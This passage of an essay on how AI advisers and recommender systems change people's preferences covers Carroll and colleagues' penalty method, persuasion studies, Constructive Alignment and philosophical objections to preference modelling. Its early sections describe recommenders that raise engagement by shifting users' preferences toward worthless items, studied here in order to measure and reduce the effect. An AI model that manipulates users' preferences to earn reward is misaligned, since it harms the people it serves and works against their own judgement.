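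A short horizon would stop this adviser. It could not complete the campaign within five months, and over a one-year horizon the campaign would not be worthwhile. But some influence increases a system's reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose that headline every time, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

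Lengthening the horizon can bring in other kinds of influence, such as forming a habit of compulsive use, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to find. A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to influence. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen. A designer who tests a system at two horizons and finds no incentive at either could still miss one in between.

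### Penalising shifts in a recommender

A designer may also try to predict a system's influence before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a method for this on simulated users. A recommender shows a user a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences then change in a way that depends on the list.

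Their method starts from records of what users saw and chose. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for the user's current preferences. A fixed formula, similar to the logistic choice rule, turns those preferences into a prediction of the next choice, so training the network to predict choices also trains it to estimate preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to pick a list. They then simulate the user's choice from that list, add both to the history, and repeat.

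They then needed a way to flag suspicious changes. They compared how much the user values the chosen items with how much the same items would be worth to the user under preferences the researchers considered safe:

$$D = \sum_t E\big[x_t^{T}u_t - x_t^{T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the chosen item, $u_t$ the user's actual preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the safe ones. If a video is worth 0.8 under the user's actual preferences and 0.3 under the safe ones, it adds 0.5 to the total. The researchers defined the safe preferences in two ways, as the user's initial preferences and as those the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random items.

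The simulated users followed an economic model in which people gradually adopt preferences that they expect will be easier to satisfy. All began with similar preferences. The researchers made users more predictable when their preferences fell in either of two regions, so that a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each, and the researchers kept another 2,500 to check it.

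The next table gives the average total value of the chosen items under each standard. In this first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The penalised versions maximised the sum of the three values instead of engagement alone.

| Recommender | Actual preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
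| long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting nearly everyone's preferences to the same point, where they chose items they would originally have found worthless. The myopic recommender shifted preferences the same way, but less. The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it would probably matter to a company paid by the click. The penalised system's higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum.

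A real designer can't see users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained on the network's simulations. The penalised recommender again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's own scores put both penalised long-horizon systems above both unpenalised ones, but the worst system's score was 7.17 instead of 3.36. A designer who used a fixed safety threshold and had no other system for comparison could have approved it.

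The researchers simulated users in an environment built so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate them. The experiment shows that a designer can sometimes detect and reduce preference shifts that a recommender induces, but it does not show how common they are. The method also depends on the formula linking preferences to choices. An error in that formula would distort the estimated preferences, although in the simulation it also made predictions of choices less accurate, so a designer could notice it.

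### How far AI systems move people

Studies of real people mostly measure opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises three of them. In a randomised experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with help from an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues (2024) reported that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that the language model GPT-4, when it had basic demographic information about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time.

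The conspiracy study is Bob's case in reverse, and it shows that a brief exchange can have a lasting effect. The 64.4% is a win rate, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. It is also a poor guide to what current systems can do, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and developers have since released much more capable models.

For recommender systems and social media, the evidence covers more people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed, though a sample that large would reveal even a tiny effect. It also cites a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This second study comes closer to the comparison in the definition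 of influence because it estimates how people would have been without the system, though only on average and for a short time.

None of these results establishes that an AI system changed a fundamental preference. Someone who stops believing in a conspiracy theory has changed a belief, and someone who posts gloomier messages may only be in a worse mood. The most direct evidence comes from the earlier experiment on patience, in which most participants moved towards the tastes of a partner whose choices a computer had generated. A program can evidently change how patient people are, at least for the length of an experiment. The persuasion results don't show whether months of contact with an assistant would permanently change someone's taste for money or free time.

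### Which influence is acceptable

Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers, so the difference between them must come from something the numbers don't measure. An obvious candidate is how the change happens. Nora Ammann (2024) calls the general question the problem of legitimate value change, and argues that because people's values are malleable, an account of what AI systems should do for them must distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

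Suppose the worker's $w$ could fall from 1 to −1 under either of two advisers. One arranges a trial month in each job, and she finds that she misses the money. The other fills her feed with colleagues' holiday photographs because people who care about pay are easier to place. Her final preference is the same in both cases, and she may be equally content with it. But the trial gave her relevant experience that could also have led her to the opposite conclusion, while the photographs served the adviser's purpose whether or not the job suited her.

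Kanwal and Tran try to turn such judgements into constraints. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, starts from the view that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system that interacts with them cannot avoid affecting what they want. Under the proposal, the system should try to improve the person's estimated well-being, but only with policies that satisfy five conditions.

Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system creates between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer that things had gone differently. Epistemic integrity forbids making the person's factual beliefs less accurate on average, where those beliefs shape preferences. Under empowerment, the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options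 open. The remaining condition, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

The function $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

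Bob's case shows why one condition is not enough. Reflective endorsement permits the conspiracy theories, because the converted Bob is glad he saw them, so it shares the weakness of final reward. Epistemic integrity forbids them if they are false. But if the worker's holiday photographs are all genuine and cause no inner conflict, she endorses the result, and the adviser is confident about what she wants, only the budget $B$ can rule them out. Kanwal and Tran leave its size open, along with the other tolerances and the choice of baseline.

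The budget as written also has two odd effects. It counts the gap again at every date, so lowering her $w$ permanently by 0.25 uses up a budget of 3 in twelve months, as much as lowering it by 1 for three months. It can also miss large changes, because the formula compares averages. If the system is equally likely to raise her $w$ by 2 or lower it by 2, the average is unchanged and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this, because it compares the whole distribution of outcomes.

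Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as one possible set, and say that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. The conditions are most useful as separate checks. If a system passes four of them but relies on a generous budget to pass the fifth, the designer at least knows that the choice of budget needs defending.

### What counts as doing nothing

Every definition of influence in this section depends on a baseline, and for many systems inaction is hard to define. A recommender, for example, has to show something. The 2022 experiment used random items as a stand-in for inaction, but these also affected the simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders led them to. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

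The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose that after a year with an automated adviser, the worker's $w$ would be 0.2:

| Baseline | Her $w$ under the baseline | Measured influence of the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| no adviser | 1.0 | −0.8, towards money |
| random job advertisements | 0.4 | −0.2, towards money |
| a human careers adviser | −0.2 | +0.4, towards time |

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison for educational software. They also point out that a person's course without the system may already reflect addiction or discrimination. Staying close to such a baseline would protect the harm. (The related worry, that people adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, applies to preferences in general and not only to those a system has touched.)

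Carroll and colleagues argue that a system still changes people when its designer avoids these difficulties by leaving influence out of the model and treating preferences as fixed. They compare this to leaving race or sex out of a hiring algorithm, which doesn't stop the algorithm from treating groups differently. Leaving out influence only takes away the designer's means of noticing it.

The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows how this could happen with an assistant that merely tries to reflect its user's values. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$ and updates it at rate $\lambda$. Contact with the assistant pulls the user back towards the estimate with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards values $E$ that suit their circumstances with strength $k$. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, the equations are

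$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + k(E_t - V_t).$$

If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, both $M$ and $V$ eventually move at that speed too. The first equation then gives $V - M = v/\lambda$, and putting this into the second gives

$$E - V = \frac{v}{k}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $k = 0.1$, a user without an assistant lags 0.1 behind circumstances. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ that learns slowly, at $\lambda = 0.05$, increases the lag to 0.5. If it learns ten times faster, the lag is only 0.14. The slow assistant delays the user's adaptation by serving outdated values. The user may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both the user and the assistant are far behind circumstances.

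Tomašev and colleagues reason about what would follow if assistants pull people towards their past values, but they assume this pull and do not measure it. Their remedy, a more adaptive assistant, works well when the user's values change for good reasons. An assistant that adapts quickly to Bob would also adapt quickly to his conversion.

The worker's adviser could measure its own effect by withholding its articles from a random half of 400 similar workers for a year. With the earlier values of $q = 0.05$ a month and $r = 0.3$, the change in one worker's rating over twelve months has a variance of $12q + 2r = 1.2$. The difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of about 0.11. The trial would probably detect an average shift of 0.3, and would easily detect the shift of 3.6 that would result if the salary articles lowered $w$ by 0.3 every month.

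## Objections to treating preferences as changeable data

That trial would measure the workers' tastes much as a medical trial measures blood pressure. Like the earlier models, it treats a preference as a quantity that has causes and that an outsider can estimate and forecast. Some philosophers object that a person's preferences are for her to decide, so forecasting them is the wrong way to treat her. Other critics doubt that there is a stable quantity to estimate, or that preferences should guide decisions even when the estimate is accurate.

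### Forecasting what a person could decide

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What do I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind she is already in. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a commitment. The worker can treat "Do I want shorter hours?" as either kind of question. If she is deliberating, she thinks about the afternoons and the money, not about evidence of her own psychology. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, adds that the conclusion she reaches is her desire, so she needs no further step to produce it.

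Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, considers what a person should believe when the evidence suggests she will fail to do what she has decided to do. Someone decides to quit smoking after reading that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed. Her doctor should expect her to smoke again. If she expects it too, her decision isn't serious, and she has little reason to move her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. Marušić concludes that when an action is up to a person, meaning that she can fail only by ceasing to try, she should base her belief about whether she will do it on her reasons for doing it, and so may rationally believe that she will succeed despite the evidence.

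Applied to preferences, the argument runs:

1. Some of the worker's preferences are hers to settle by considering reasons.
2. She should settle them by those reasons, not by evidence about what she is likely to want.
3. A preference model uses only evidence of that kind.
4. So anyone who relies on the model treats her decision as an event that will merely happen to her.

The first premise covers only some preferences, since Moran accepts that not every attitude is open to deliberation. The worker can't reason herself out of finding free days dull, so forecasting her boredom is no more disrespectful than forecasting that she will be tired after a night shift. The argument applies to preferences that are closer to judgements, such as a considered view that family time matters more than a larger house.

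Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives good reason to reject the second premise as it stands. Whether someone will do something and whether to do it are different questions, and no prediction can replace a decision. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them, you won't walk intentionally until you decide to. But believing a prediction doesn't prevent you from deciding. If a friend tells you confidently that you will adopt a child, you can believe her while still working out whether to do it.

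Hieronymi argues that a problem arises when people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a book review but expects that he won't finish it, so he does better to act on that prediction and decline the invitation. Hieronymi also discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre may reveal a friend's secret in harmless company if he would otherwise blurt it out where it would do more damage. But expecting to betray his friend eventually doesn't justify revealing the secret to impress a popular crowd.

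The worker can use her forecast in the same two ways. Suppose she thinks it would be shallow to care more about money, and the drift model gives a 68% chance that in ten months she will prefer the better pay. She can arrange regular plans with friends to remind herself why she wanted the time. By White's standard, she shouldn't use the forecast as an excuse to take the money now. If she doesn't object to her likely future preference, she can treat the forecast as ordinary information.

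An adviser is in a different position from the worker, because it was never up to the adviser to settle the worker's preferences. Marušić thinks that outsiders such as the smoker's doctor should follow the evidence. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with Marshall, he describes a runner who has an 80% chance of getting a marathon place in a lottery, and an 80% chance of running if she gets one. An onlooker multiplies the two and gives her a 64% chance of running. The runner should make her plans depend on the lottery, but treat the second figure as a measure of how much training and resolve she will need.

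Marušić also discusses people who receive a promise, who normally take the promiser at her word instead of calculating the odds that she will keep it. The worker's adviser is somewhere between the onlooker and the friend. The worker may want the adviser to trust her when she says she will stick with the shorter hours, but the adviser could hardly judge whether to trust her without going back to evidence about how she has kept similar resolutions.

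The dispute arises in medicine, where Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a plan to train a language model on a patient's own writings and records. If the patient loses the capacity to decide, the model would predict which treatment they would have chosen. An early prototype from another team reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Relatives do about as well. A systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, found that they misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

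*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the original proposal, describes simply getting the right answer as one way of respecting a person's autonomy, but critics think it also matters how one gets it. Funer and Hempeler rank a forecast below an advance directive, partly because the directive is more direct evidence. They also adopt Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that signing a directive is an act of deciding as well as evidence of what the patient would choose. Supporters of prediction accept this ranking and want forecasts for patients who left no clear instructions and can't be asked. In those cases, a forecast doesn't override anything the patient decided.

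The worker's automated adviser should likewise keep her instructions separate from her answers. After her January rating, the drift filter gave an 81% chance that she preferred the better-paid job. Suppose she tells the adviser a few days later to accept the job with shorter hours. If the adviser treats this as one more noisy choice, the chance falls only to about 56%, and it accepts the better-paid job. It should instead follow her instruction, and at most use the forecast as a reason to ask first whether she is sure.

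A forecast can also help someone decide. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the model draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent to correct and approve it. The approved document then has the authority of a decision, even though its first draft was a prediction.

### Preferences made up on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where one gamble offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. Another offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Many people choose the safer gamble in such pairs but demand more money to give up the other, apparently because a question about price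 draws attention to the size of the prize.

Slovic and others took these reversals as evidence that people often construct preferences when asked. If a preference existed beforehand, two equivalent questions should produce the same ranking. Since they often don't, a critic can argue that a drift model tracks preferences the adviser's questions created.

Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Suppose the worker starts at $w = 0.2$ and picks the shorter hours each month when asked, and each pick raises $w$ by 0.05. After a year, $w$ is 0.8, and the adviser may report a trend that the questions caused. Asking a random half of similar workers less often would reveal the effect.

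Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis offers a rival explanation for the reversals. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. In support, John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less reluctant than novices to exchange an item they had just received. But when Plott and David Grether tried in 1979 to show that careless experimental methods caused the reversals, the reversals still occurred. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later argued that repeated markets can pull people's valuations towards the prices they see. More consistent answers may therefore reflect the market rather than a pre-existing preference. In any case, few people choose a long-term job often enough to get much practice.

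A better reply is to model the construction. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that the weight people give each feature depends on the kind of question. In a simple version for the worker, let $T = 3$ be the value of the time saved and $M = 2$ the value of the extra pay. A question of type $k$ multiplies the weight of pay by $a_k$:

$$w_k = T - a_k M.$$

If the adviser asks her to choose a job, $a_k = 1$ and $w_k = 1$. If the adviser asks what salary would make up for the lost hours, she is thinking about money, so $a_k$ might be 1.6 and $w_k$ would be −0.2. An adviser who asked the first question in March and the second in January would record a fall of 1.2, although nothing about her had changed.

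So answers can depend on the question even when something stable produces them. The adviser can still track changes in $T$ and $M$ by asking the same kind of question each time. The order of questions may also matter. Kanwal and Tran mention models, using mathematics from quantum theory, in which answering one question changes the state that the next one measures. Asking different workers the questions in different orders, as in a long questionnaire, would reveal any effect of order.

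The adviser still doesn't know which job to recommend when one kind of question gives 1 and another gives −0.2. More data would only make the two numbers more precise. The adviser can again ask the worker which answer she stands by, though her reply may be a new preference, constructed after considering more than she had before. If every reasonable way of asking favours the same job, the adviser can recommend it without knowing whether the worker's preference existed before she was asked.

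### Experiences nobody can value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work raised a doubt about Pettigrew's comparisons between selves, set out a more general problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they can't learn any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what people value. Becoming a parent typically does both. To choose by expected utility, a person must assign a utility to each outcome. She can't do this beforehand if the utility of having a child depends on what it will be like for her, which she can learn only by having one. Paul concludes that she can't choose rationally in the ordinary way, by imagining each life and picking the one she expects to prefer.

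Pettigrew replies that a prospective parent who doesn't know the utility of having a child can assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose a life without children is worth 5 to her. Reports from people like her suggest a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 8 and a 40% chance that it would be worth 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so she should have a child. Adaptive utility, described earlier, handles unfamiliar jobs in the same way.

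Paul replies that data on the satisfaction of parents of similar age and income may be a poor guide to how a prospective parent will respond to having a child. She also thinks that a person who decides by such data gives up something important. Most people want a choice like this to reflect how they see their own life, and the data leave that out.

The table has another weakness, because parenthood has changed the people who supplied it, and they rate their lives by the values they have now. She cannot learn from any survey of parents what their ratings would be on a scale that also fits her present values. If the outcome they call 8 is worth only 6 on that scale, the expected utility of having a child falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, and the recommendation reverses.

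Pettigrew convincingly answers the claim that a woman can't choose rationally whether to have a child. Remaining childless is also a choice, and poor evidence is a reason to use a wider probability distribution rather than to do without one. Pettigrew's reply doesn't answer Paul's concern about whose choice it is, but Hieronymi's distinction helps here, since a person can consult the figures and still decide for her own reasons.

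Paul suggests one such reason. The person may want to discover what the new life is like, whether or not she will enjoy it. She has this preference now, so an adviser can ask her about it. If the discovery itself is worth 1 to her, having a child is worth 5.4 even on the less favourable scale, which is again more than 5.

A modeller should widen the distribution when the child is born, as suggested earlier, and should also treat the parent's later satisfaction as only weak evidence that the forecast was right. Earp and colleagues make a similar point about patients who regain the capacity to decide. If illness or treatment has changed them, what they say afterwards may differ from what they would have said before. The problem is much milder for the worker choosing a job, because she has already spent a summer with a free weekday.

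### Working towards a value

People also try to change their own values. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses someone who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She may have to bribe herself to stay awake through a symphony. Callard calls her an aspirant. Unlike an ambitious person, who already knows how much she values her goal, an aspirant knows that her grasp of its value is poor and hopes to improve it. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts for a reason she can already feel, such as pleasing the teacher, while expecting to replace it with a better one she can't yet fully appreciate.

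If Callard is right, this student's change is neither drift nor discovery. She largely brings it about herself, whereas drift happens to a person, and she has no hidden love of music to discover.

A modeller can reply by adding her effort to the equation. Suppose the worker wants the shorter hours so that she can learn the cello and come to love playing it. Her taste for spending her free time this way is $w = -1$ at first, because she finds practising tedious. Each month of practice closes a tenth of the gap to 2:

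$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1\,a_t\,(2 - w_t),$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if she practises that month and 0 if she doesn't. Her taste becomes positive after four months and reaches 1.15 after a year. An adviser who looked only at her current ratings would tell her to give up in the first month.

The equation sets the target at 2 in advance, but she can't say beforehand what loving the cello will amount to. It also has no term for her reasons. With a target of −2 and "spends the month among colleagues who talk about salaries" in place of practice, the same equation would describe a worker who absorbs a taste for money. She might regard the first change as an achievement and the second as something that happened to her, and the difference is in her reasons.

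Callard may also claim more than she needs to. The student's present wish to become a music lover and trust in people who already love music explain much of the student's behaviour, without appeal to a special kind of reason. Callard would answer that the wish includes a partial grasp of music's value. An adviser doesn't have to settle this, because both accounts imply that boredom in the second week is not a good reason for the student to stop.

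The adviser should therefore record what the worker is trying to value separately from what she enjoys now, and agree with her on a date to review that aspiration. With a noise variance of 0.3, a rating of −1 after two months is only about one standard deviation below what the equation predicts, so it is little evidence that the lessons aren't working. After a year, the same rating would be nearly four standard deviations below the prediction, and she should consider whether the lessons are working. The aspiration has to be her own, because a system that could assign aspirations to people could justify almost any influence on them.

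### Preferences formed under deprivation

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can get. He illustrates the idea with Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the treatment of women. People who have lacked something for a long time may stop wanting it because wanting it is painful. Their preferences would then reflect the deprivation rather than what is good for them. Even if a model tracked those preferences accurately, satisfying them would be a poor measure of how well people had been served.

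Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, even though Sen argued that widows were particularly deprived. A planner who allocated clinic visits by the number of complaints would give widowers nearly twenty times as many per head. Strictly, these answers are beliefs about health, not preferences, but low expectations can distort what people ask for in the same way. Nussbaum proposes that governments secure a list of capabilities, such as being able to have good health and move about freely, whether or not people demand them.

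Elster objected more narrowly to adaptation that happens without a person's awareness, and thought that someone who deliberately adapts her preferences to her circumstances can remain autonomous. As a test, he suggested that a preference that changed because an option was unavailable should change back when the option returns, while one that changed through learning should not.

Suppose the worker applies for five jobs with short hours and gets none, and her rating of shorter hours falls from 1 to −0.5. Then an employer offers her one. If her rating recovers, she had probably adapted to rejection. If it stays low because her free days that summer bored her, she had learned that she likes free time less than she thought. A model fitted only to her ratings can't distinguish these cases before the offer, so the adviser should also record which jobs were open to her each time she answered. Even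 after the offer, her rating may stay low because of adaptation, since a habit of expecting little may outlast its cause.

Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). People constantly adjust what they want to what is possible, and they are often right to do so. A runner who damages a knee and comes to prefer swimming isn't deceiving herself about running. For Bruckner, whether such a preference is worth pursuing depends on how the person appraises it, not on how she came to have it. On this view, an outsider can't dismiss the wishes of poor or disabled people simply because their options were limited.

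His criterion is weakest where the deprivation also shaped the standards a person judges her preferences by. A widow who has always heard that her health doesn't matter may reflect carefully and still endorse asking for nothing. Trying the alternative, or talking to women who have, would help, but she might still endorse the old preference. An adaptive history is therefore a reason to check a preference more carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify overriding one.

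This means a modeller can't treat low demand for something basic as enough reason to provide less of it. One approach is to set a minimum standard first, then follow the person's preferences among the options that meet it. If the worker accepts unpaid overtime because every employer she has had expected it, her adviser should still tell her that she may be entitled to payment, and look for jobs that pay for overtime. If she then prefers a job with unpaid overtime for some other reason, and the law allows it, the adviser has to decide whether the standard was meant to inform her choice or restrict it.

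### Replacing preferences with reasons or roles

A minimum standard has to come from somewhere other than preference data. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems altogether. In their view, preferences don't capture the content of people's values, and a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. They add that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

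*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) supports the first part of this argument. An ordering that puts A above B and B above C doesn't record why the person holds it. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. Each correction requires a judgement about which preferences are distorted, and that judgement can't come from the ordering. The worker who learns from a trial month and the one whose adviser fills her feed with holiday photographs can end up with the same $w$.

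Utility theory can answer part of the complaint about incomparable values. Suppose the worker has no preference between the two jobs, and the better-paid one then offers another £500 a year. If the jobs had been equal, she should now prefer the better-paid one. If she still has no preference, no single utility function can represent her preferences, and neither can a utility distribution, because it assumes she has a definite preference that the adviser doesn't know.

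The adviser can instead give her a set of taste weights, say every $w$ from −1 to 1, and recommend a job only if it is better under all of them. At the earlier rate of 0.25 per £1,000, the extra £500 moves the set to between −1.125 and 0.875. The set still contains both positive and negative values, so the model correctly shows no preference. However, this method will often leave the adviser with nothing to recommend.

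Critics are right that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, but a model of what someone wants doesn't have to settle what others may do about it. Recent work on patients shows how such a model can fit with norms for acting on it. Surrogates are usually supposed to decide as the patient would have, so their role requires them to predict the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues defend their predictor partly on this basis. Funer and Hempeler set out an order for surrogates to follow, starting with the patient's stated wishes, then presumed preferences, then best interests. That order is a norm for the surrogate's role, and its second step requires a preference model. These papers are about medicine, not AI alignment in general, but they count against the idea that role-based standards make preferences unnecessary.

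The same is true of the worker's adviser. A reasonable standard would forbid job advisers from sending clients articles designed to make them easier to place. It would require advisers to tell clients about any commission from employers and to find out what each client wants, including, for a long contract, how her wants may change.

The proposal to negotiate standards still depends partly on preferences, because workers, employers and the companies that build advisers will each argue partly from what they want. If those wants change, an agreed standard can go out of date, as the worker's March answer did, and the parties will need a way to tell when to renegotiate.
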